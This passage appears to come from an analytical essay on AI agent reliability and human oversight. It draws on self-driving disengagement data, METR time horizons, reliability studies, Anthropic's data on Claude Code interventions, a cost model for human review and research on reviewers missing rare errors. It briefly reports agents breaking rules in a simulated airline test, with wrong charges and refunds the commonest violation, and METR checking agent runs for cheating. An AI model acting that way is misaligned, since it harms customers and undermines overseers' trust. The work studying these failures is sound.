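But according to the analysis, even a model with a good record can't show that the latest version of the software is reliable. An update could make failures much more frequent, and the model's forecast wouldn't change until the next failure.

### What California requires now

California has now abandoned the measure. New rules took effect on 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies report several other things instead, as set out in California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026):

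- System failures: in tests with a safety driver, each time the driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. Precautionary takeovers no longer count.
- Immobilisations: each time a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and a person had to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.
- Hard braking: sudden drops in speed during tests on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more.
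- Miles and collisions: for both test vehicles and commercial fleets.

Companies send most of the testing reports monthly, starting on 26 August 2026. Commercial fleets report immobilisations and mileage every quarter, with the first reports due by 30 September. Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

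The biggest improvement is that the rules cover commercial fleets. Legislators had tried to cover them earlier. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) said the state collected no data once a company moved from testing to full deployment, and would have required disengagement reports from commercial fleets as well. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

The new reports still leave out much of the help that cars receive. Under the definition, a car is not immobilised if it stops, waits for a remote assistant's advice and then drives on by itself. Waymo would have had to report at most about 60 of the 1,593 long stops its cars made during the San Francisco power cut under the new rules. The vetoed bill would have counted any car that couldn't continue for three minutes, however it got moving again.

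According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must also complete at least 50,000 miles of testing for cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before they can remove the safety driver, and the same distance again without a driver before they can offer a commercial service. At Waymo's 2025 rate, a company would see two or three disengagements in 50,000 miles, far too few to measure a trend.

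### Equal work, equal time or slowing progress

The disengagement record contains almost no evidence on whether each nine (a tenfold reduction in the disengagement rate) takes equal work, because California never asked companies how many engineers they employed or how much they spent. Mileage is the nearest substitute, though a poor one. Waymo's total test mileage nationwide grew from 4 million to 10 million in 2018, while its disengagement rate in California halved. If every further halving took the same 2.5-fold growth in mileage, a nine would take about twenty times the mileage accumulated so far. Each nine would then require far more driving than the one before, though a rapidly growing fleet could still complete each in about the same number of years. This estimate rests on one company's experience in one year.

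Cruise's record gives some support to the idea that each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold drop in the failure rate, takes equal time. Its pace in a single city stayed between roughly two and five years per nine. Waymo's published figures don't fit this idea. If Waymo had kept up its 2015 to 2019 pace of improvement, it would have reported about 455,000 miles per disengagement in 2025, 24 times the actual figure.

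Improvement in the published disengagement figures slowed, but the data can't separate a real slowdown in progress from a change in what the companies were testing. Waymo was moving its safety drivers to harder roads and taking its easier miles out of the record, which would flatten the figures even if the software kept improving at the same rate. Its business clearly did not stall, since its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

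Forecasters who apply the pace of progress in self-driving cars to AI agents can defend anything from about two years per nine of reliability, based on Cruise's early record, to about eight, based on Waymo's full decade. If an agent needed three more nines, human review would last between about six and 24 years.

Waymo and Cruise removed safety drivers at very different disengagement rates and on roads of very different difficulty, so the record doesn't show how reliable a car must be before it can run without one. Waymo first ran cars without a working safety driver near Phoenix in 2017, when its California tests averaged 5,596 miles per disengagement. It opened the service to the public in 2020, when the average was 29,945 miles. Cruise opened its driverless rides just after a year in which it averaged 41,700 miles, the highest of the three figures, but it later lost its permits.

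## How fast AI agents are becoming reliable

California's disengagement reports suggest that self-driving cars took about two to eight years to gain each nine of reliability. Nobody publishes an equivalent record for AI agents at work, so the main evidence of how fast they are improving comes from tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If agents are equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, that pace adds a nine in about a year.

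### How METR measures agents

METR gives agents self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can mark right or wrong. To measure each task's length, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The professionals have about five years' experience on average but, much like new hires, no background on the project. An agent then attempts each task six times, and people check any attempts that look like cheating. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and reads the agent's time horizons off that curve.

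METR has had to keep adding longer tasks to its test set. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) soon described the new set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best agents could already do most of it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

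The November update added harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, the best public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models also usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure doesn't cover those tasks.

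Epoch AI similarly cautions that it found the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. The evidence for fast progress is therefore strongest for the work that least needs a human reviewer, because the same automatic checks can do some of the reviewing.

### From 50% success to 99%

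An agent that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check everything it does. METR also reports 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. It says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Those horizons would then double about as often, but start from much shorter tasks.

The constant-hazard model gives an estimate of how much shorter. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed it in 2025 as an explanation of METR's results. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and any failure ruins the task. It then completes a task of *t* hours with probability e^(−λt). That probability is one half when *t* is the 50% horizon, T(50%), so λ = ln 2 ÷ T(50%). Setting the probability to *p* instead and solving for *t* gives:

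T(p) = T(50%) × ln(1/p) ÷ ln 2

The table applies this to an agent with a 27-hour horizon and shows how long each shorter horizon would take to reach 27 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Time horizon | Doublings needed to reach 27 hours | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 1.6 | 6 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6.1 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 9.4 | 34 |

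Under this model, today's best agents can do 27-hour tasks half the time, but only 23-minute tasks 99% of the time. Agents reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about 22 months after they reach 50%.

A tenfold longer horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months. Once failures are rare, it also cuts the failure rate on any given task about tenfold. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a one-hour task 97.5% of the time. At the current pace, agents would reach 99% in about five months, 99.9% in 17 months and 99.99% in 29 months. An employer willing to accept one failure in every 1,000 one-hour tasks could stop checking those tasks in about April 2028.

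METR's estimate of the pace has varied with the period and the set of tasks. The first three rows below come from its January 2026 release.

| Period | Doubling time | Time per nine | How far the 99% horizon trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.8 years |

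Even the slowest of these rates is a little faster than Cruise's rate during its first tenfold improvement, which took two years. If the pace fell back to its long-run average, the employer waiting for 99.9% would wait about 30 months instead of 17.

The doubling time seems fairly trustworthy as a description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it after allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and it changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would move the dates above by about four months in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on its harder tasks, which could change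 the doubling time too.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula is too optimistic about the 80% horizon, the only high-reliability horizon METR measures. METR's original figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). The formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons held for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 4.9 hours rather than the formula's 8.7 hours.

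The gap widens at higher success rates. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which is flatter than the constant-hazard curve. If a 27-hour agent's logistic curve had the slope implied by GPT-5's two figures, its 99% horizon would be about 6 minutes, rather than the 23 minutes given by the constant-hazard curve. That horizon would trail the 50% horizon by 29 months, and each further nine of reliability would take about 15 months. These estimates are a long extrapolation from one older model, and they depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

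OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work also suggest that agents' success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. Squaring that gives about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but agents completed 35%. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, which predicts about 5% of the longer ones, and they completed 13%.

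Agents' success rates probably fall slowly with task length because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Agents find some long tasks easy and fail at some short ones. The slow decline makes it more feasible to give an agent a long task, but it also makes 99% success harder to reach, because shortening the task prevents fewer failures.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, he found that longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

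The formula puts the 99% horizon at 23 minutes and the 99.9% horizon at 2.3 minutes, both within that flat stretch. It implies that an agent fails ten times as often on a 23-minute task as on a 2.3-minute one, but if Fithian is right, the two failure rates are nearly equal. An agent that fails slightly more than 1% of tasks in that range might have a 99% horizon of only a minute or two, and a small improvement could then lift the horizon to half an hour. Horizons at high reliability could therefore grow in jumps that don't appear in the 50% trend.

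Agents also fail some tasks every time. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A constant hazard would have produced mixed results on nearly all the tasks.

Suppose 2% of a company's invoices use a layout that its agent always misreads. The agent can't read more than 98% of the invoices correctly until a developer fixes that fault, however short the invoices are. But the fault is easy to supervise once somebody has found it, because a person needs to check only the invoices with that layout.

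### How much harder real work is

METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people, unstated background and results that a program can't grade. In the OpenAI figures, agents had a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research work was probably about two hours in October, far below the 27 hours that METR measured on its tasks.

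Those agents were still improving quickly. They completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. At METR's pace it would have nearly quadrupled, which is also consistent with these figures. The Rundown AI cautions that the mix of tasks changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

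In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the difference is much larger at higher success rates. He compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with 80% horizons estimated from METR's trend. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply that agents had an 80% success rate on real research tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

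Naam converted scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons, so errors in that conversion affect his ratios. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil, and METR tries to exclude such tasks from its tests. But a 12-minute horizon at 80% success is reasonably consistent with OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks. If performance on real work follows the same trend as performance on METR's tests, only later, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the delay is longer.

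Reliability also varies widely between kinds of work, which averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A researcher at OpenAI could reasonably review much less of the agents' work on training-run checks than of their inference code.

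An AI agent may succeed at a task and still fall short of what an employer expects. Epoch AI gave its own staff's work to six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on its capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

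### Whether better agents are more dependable

These figures all count successes. Two agents that each succeed 90% of the time can need very different amounts of supervision, depending on whether anyone can tell in advance which tasks they will get wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures reliability separately from accuracy. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

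The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as browsing the web and handling files. They also attempted 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

The team divided reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

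| Dimension | How the team tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, steps and costs | Low in all models, and often no better in larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected faults at a 20% rate | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA they had not become better at telling their successes from their failures |
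| Safety | Used an AI judge to look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate. The team concludes that making agents more capable may not be enough to make them dependable.

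Part of the apparent contradiction with METR's rapid doubling comes from the definitions. The study scores consistency of outcome on each task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeed. An agent therefore scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time. If a new model succeeds at three runs out of five on a task that the old one always failed, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, even though it is clearly better by METR's measure.

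A supervisor might still find the old model easier to manage on that task, because everyone knew not to give it the job. The new model succeeds often enough that people are tempted to use it, but it fails too often to work unsupervised. Many tasks may pass through this stage as agents improve, so consistency scores could stay flat for years while accuracy rises. The scores would start to climb once most tasks were past this stage, so their slow growth so far is weak evidence about the next few years.

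Predictability matters more directly for human review. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 150. If the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, the 150 answers it is least sure of might include 90 of the mistakes. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, those 150 will include only about 15. The lack of progress on GAIA is therefore the study's most worrying result for anyone who hopes agents will ask for help when they need it.

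The study is limited to two tests, with one software setup for each, and it acknowledges that settings meant to reduce randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in use. The newest models it covers, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are already out of date. But its argument about autonomy doesn't depend on any particular model. A person who reads a coding assistant's suggestions catches many of its errors, so an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

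### How often people step in

The nearest counterpart to the disengagement reports is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them involving its coding agent, Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

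At that rate, a tenfold fall in interventions would take about 19 months. This is slower than METR's current trend, which implies a tenfold fall in failures every year, and close to the fastest pace recorded for cars. But the estimate rests on two averages from one company, four months apart. The employees may have changed what they asked for or got used to stepping in less.

Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of Claude's turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Treating interruptions as disengagements could therefore make the agent appear to get worse the longer a person uses it.

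Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. They let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, much as a safety driver does.

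Like disengagements, interruptions happen for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. A log of interruptions therefore gives a rough idea of how often people want to redirect an agent but is a poor count of its errors.

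Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These stops resemble a self-driving car's requests for remote assistance, and a count of human interruptions doesn't include them. Anthropic takes them as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

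How long people let agents run is different from how reliable the agents are. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January. The increase was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that it came partly from growing trust and more ambitious projects. Anthropic thinks its models could handle more independence than people give them.

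People don't always supervise AI agents most closely where mistakes are most likely. On the interface that other companies use to build products with Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those in the most complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may set the harder tasks. Light supervision is therefore poor evidence that an agent is reliable.

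OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own researchers, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An employer who counted only finished tasks would have greatly overestimated the agents' independence.

Even a very low rate of intervention can be hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic suspects that approval can also become a habit. On several of its plans, the default is now a mode that lets Claude work longer without interruption. Fewer requests will lead to fewer recorded refusals, so this evidence will become scarcer as agents work more independently, just as California's did when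 cars moved from testing into commercial service.

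## When human review stops being worth its cost

Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission requests, so most of their checks change nothing. A check that rarely finds an error can still be worth making if the few errors it stops would have been expensive. Whether an employer should keep paying for review depends mainly on how much failures cost and how many the reviewer catches.

### The break-even rule

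Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its tasks wrong, and each error costs its employer *L* on average. A reviewer costs *k* per task and catches a share *c* of the errors in time to prevent the loss. Without review, the employer loses *eL* per task on average. With review, the employer pays *k* and still loses *e*(1 − *c*)*L* to the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore the cheaper choice if

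k + e(1 − c)L < eL

Subtracting *e*(1 − *c*)*L* from both sides gives the break-even rule:

k < e × c × L

Review pays as long as the error rate, times the share caught, times the loss per error, exceeds the cost of a check.

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each check, a check costs $10. If checks catch 70% of errors and an error costs $1,000, review stops being worth its cost once the error rate falls below $10 ÷ (0.7 × $1,000), or about 1.4%. If an error costs $1 million, that threshold drops to about 1 in 70,000.

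The second threshold is a thousand times lower than the first. An agent whose error rate fell tenfold every year, roughly the pace that METR's tests imply, would reach the second threshold three years after the first. At the slower pace recorded for self-driving cars, the gap would be at least six years. Human review therefore ends on different dates, even for one agent at one company.

The loss per error is an average, and one expensive error can account for most of it. The agent in the earlier example does 10,000 tasks and makes 99 mistakes that cost $10 each and one that costs $100,000. The average loss is about $1,010 per error and the error rate is 1%, so checking every task at $10 each would cost $100,000 and prevent about $71,000 in losses.

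But suppose the $100,000 mistake can happen only when the agent changes a supplier's bank details, which it does in 1,000 of the tasks. Checking only those tasks would cost $10,000 and save $70,000 on average. An employer who knows which tasks are dangerous can stop reviewing most of an agent's work well before it makes sense to end review entirely.

### What the rule leaves out

A company that applies the rule may count only its own losses. If an agent leaks customers' records, the company might lose $100,000 in business while its customers lose $1 million. If the company ignores its customers' losses, it will stop reviewing while the agent's error rate is still about ten times too high. Liability can correct this by making the company pay for the harm it causes, but only if the victims can trace the harm to the company and prove it.

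The law can require human review even after it stops being worth its cost. If a qualified person must sign a document, the employer has to pay for that person however rarely the agent errs. But the signer may not read the document carefully, so the employer can end up paying for review without getting much benefit from it.

The rule also leaves out what the developer learns. Suppose each caught error leads to a repair that prevents nine more $1,000 errors of the same kind. Catching one error is then worth $10,000, and the threshold for a $10 check falls from 1.4% to 0.14%. The benefit is largest for new kinds of error, because catching the same fault for the hundredth time teaches the developer little. A company that buys its agent may ignore this benefit, since most of it goes to the developer and its other customers.

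### Whether people notice rare errors

The calculation assumed that the reviewer always catches 70% of errors. That share may fall as the agent improves, because people find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely happens.

In Google's early freeway trial in autumn 2012, employees commuting in self-driving cars stopped paying attention. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), these volunteers had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew a camera was filming them. In CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* (2017), Waymo's chief executive described people sleeping, staring at their phones and putting on makeup while the cars travelled at up to 56 miles per hour.

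Those volunteers were commuters with no particular training, whereas Uber's safety drivers had at least three weeks of training and watching the road was their job. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cabin video to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

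| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
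| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Turns the wheel |

Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its drivers to expect this.

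The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had also removed other protections. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars but meant the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warnings and automatic braking whenever the car was driving itself, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated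 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

If two people each independently catch 70% of dangers, together they miss 9%, and removing one of them raises that to 30%. Uber's second person had other work to do, so the real effect of removing that person may have been smaller. But the NTSB thought a second person could also remind the driver to do her job.

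NTSB treated the driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation, even though she was also breaking Uber's rules. It cited research in settings from air traffic control to industrial monitoring, and wrote that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when they are rare and that "humans are very poor at this task." One crash can't show how often safety drivers stop watching, but Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in the previous year, even though it seldom looked at its cabin video.

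After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Measures like these probably help a company catch a larger share of errors, but they also raise the cost of each check.

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence about the effect of rarity, because researchers can change how often a target appears and keep everything else the same. In a typical experiment, people look at images and say whether each contains a target, such as a knife in a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed quadrupled when researchers cut the share of simulated bags containing a target from 50% to 1%.

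Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They note that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Radiologists and airport security officers were not reliably better than novices at resisting the effect. High stakes don't seem to prevent it either. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that drivers watching road videos missed rare hazards even when they were very dangerous.

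The combined results suggest that people remain about as good at telling targets from harmless objects, but want more evidence before they report one. Imagine a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound work. If they became more reluctant to flag work but no less skilled, they might catch 65% of errors and wrongly flag 1.5% of sound work. (These figures come from a standard model in which the evidence for an error follows a bell curve.) When 1% of the work is wrong, this change reduces the reviewer's total mistakes from 10% of tasks to less than 2%. The extra caution makes sense if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if a missed error costs $1 million and a false alarm wastes ten minutes.

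In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. That sounds more like Google's commuters than like someone who is paying attention but reluctant to raise an alarm, though the same reviewer could have both problems.

The laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for people who review agents. In many experiments, participants were told after every image whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when they were. Reviewers at work seldom get such quick feedback. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, perhaps because weaker results went unpublished. On the other hand, few experiments made targets rarer than 1%, and a $1 million error is worth checking for at far lower rates. Finding a knife in an image also differs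 from following an agent's reasoning through a long contract, so the experiments are better evidence that the catch rate can fall than of how far it will fall.

Many attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies, only one of which helped people find them. That remedy was to insert short runs of images in which targets were common and tell people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. Filming people as they search improves their overall performance but doesn't remove the extra misses caused by rarity.

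Planting known targets among the real images is more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among letter Ls, where 10% of the real images contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 images with known answers. In later experiments, the benefit depended on the planted targets closely resembling the real ones. Many countries already require airports to use similar software, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

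An employer could plant errors in an agent's work in the same way and, before the work went out, remove any that the reviewer missed. This would also measure the reviewer's catch rate, which few employers know and which they need to apply the break-even rule. If a reviewer finds 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%. They could catch a much smaller share of the kinds of errors that nobody has thought to plant.

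### When the reviewer introduces the error

The break-even rule assumes that a reviewer can miss errors but never cause them. This assumption is sometimes wrong, as a school bus incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January shows. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, based partly on video evidence.

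A school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law required oncoming traffic to stop, and an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. Several other drivers went past. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. NTSB is still investigating and has not yet determined the probable cause.

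Waymo's software had made the same mistake before. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and Waymo's December recall, which updated the software in 3,067 vehicles. A month after the recall, this car stopped correctly, then drove on because of a person's answer.

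We can add such mistakes to the rule. Suppose the reviewer also turns a share *g* of sound tasks into errors that cost as much as the agent's own. Review then pays if

k < (ec − (1 − e)g) × L

If the reviewer catches 70% of errors but introduces an error into one of every 1,000 correct tasks, the threshold for $1,000 errors rises only from 1.4% to 1.6%. The threshold for $1 million errors rises from 1 in 70,000 to about 1 in 700. Below that error rate, the reviewer causes more errors than they prevent, so review would do harm even if it were free.

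The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, because there are no public data on how often reviewers or remote assistants spoil good work. Many reviewers can't do this kind of damage. Someone who can only block a payment may delay a valid one, but can't send money to the wrong account. The risk is greatest when a person can instruct an agent or overrule its caution, as the assistant in Michigan did. That risk is partly offset when the agent asks for help only with cases it finds difficult, because it is more likely to get those wrong on its own. An employer could also require a second opinion before anyone overrules an agent that has stopped itself.

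### A company that doubled its output

The evidence on AI agents is less direct than the evidence from these driving cases, because hardly anyone has measured how many errors reviewers of agents' work catch. But one software company shows what can happen when there is more work than reviewers can handle. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

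Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by adding automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

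People still reviewed more code in total than before. But the share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% of a much larger total, so the number of these changes grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, which is some evidence that the company could manage with less human review. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught few serious errors, or perhaps the automated reviewers caught them instead. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters to a company that has no automated reviewers.

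A revert rate also misses problems that nobody has noticed and those that programmers fix with a new change instead of undoing the old one, as they often do. The study estimates that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The data don't show whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this finding relies on a rough matching of changes.

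The number of failures also grew, even though the rate didn't rise. By the same estimates, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, but other changes grew faster. The rate also doesn't measure severity, since a misplaced button and a leak of customer data each count as one revert. It leaves out code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower or hidden harms.

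The study also suggests that human review causes delay as well as taking up the reviewer's time. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first human review to acceptance, after allowing for the author, the month and the size of the change. If a day's delay to a product costs money, the employer should add that cost to *k*.

Automated review can make human review stop being worth its cost sooner. Suppose software checks an agent's work first and catches 80% of its errors at almost no cost. Only a fifth of the errors then reach the human reviewer, so if each error costs $1,000, human review stops being worth its cost when the agent's error rate falls below 7.1% instead of 1.4%. This assumes that the person still catches 70% of the remaining errors. The person may well catch fewer, because those errors are rarer and the software has already missed them.

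### The rule with a lower catch rate

The hypothetical reviewer who became reluctant to raise alarms went from catching 90% of errors to catching 65%. The same change in the standard of evidence would take a reviewer who started at 70% down to about 35%. Catch rates can be much lower than that. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets. The table shows the error rate below which a $10 check costs more than it saves.

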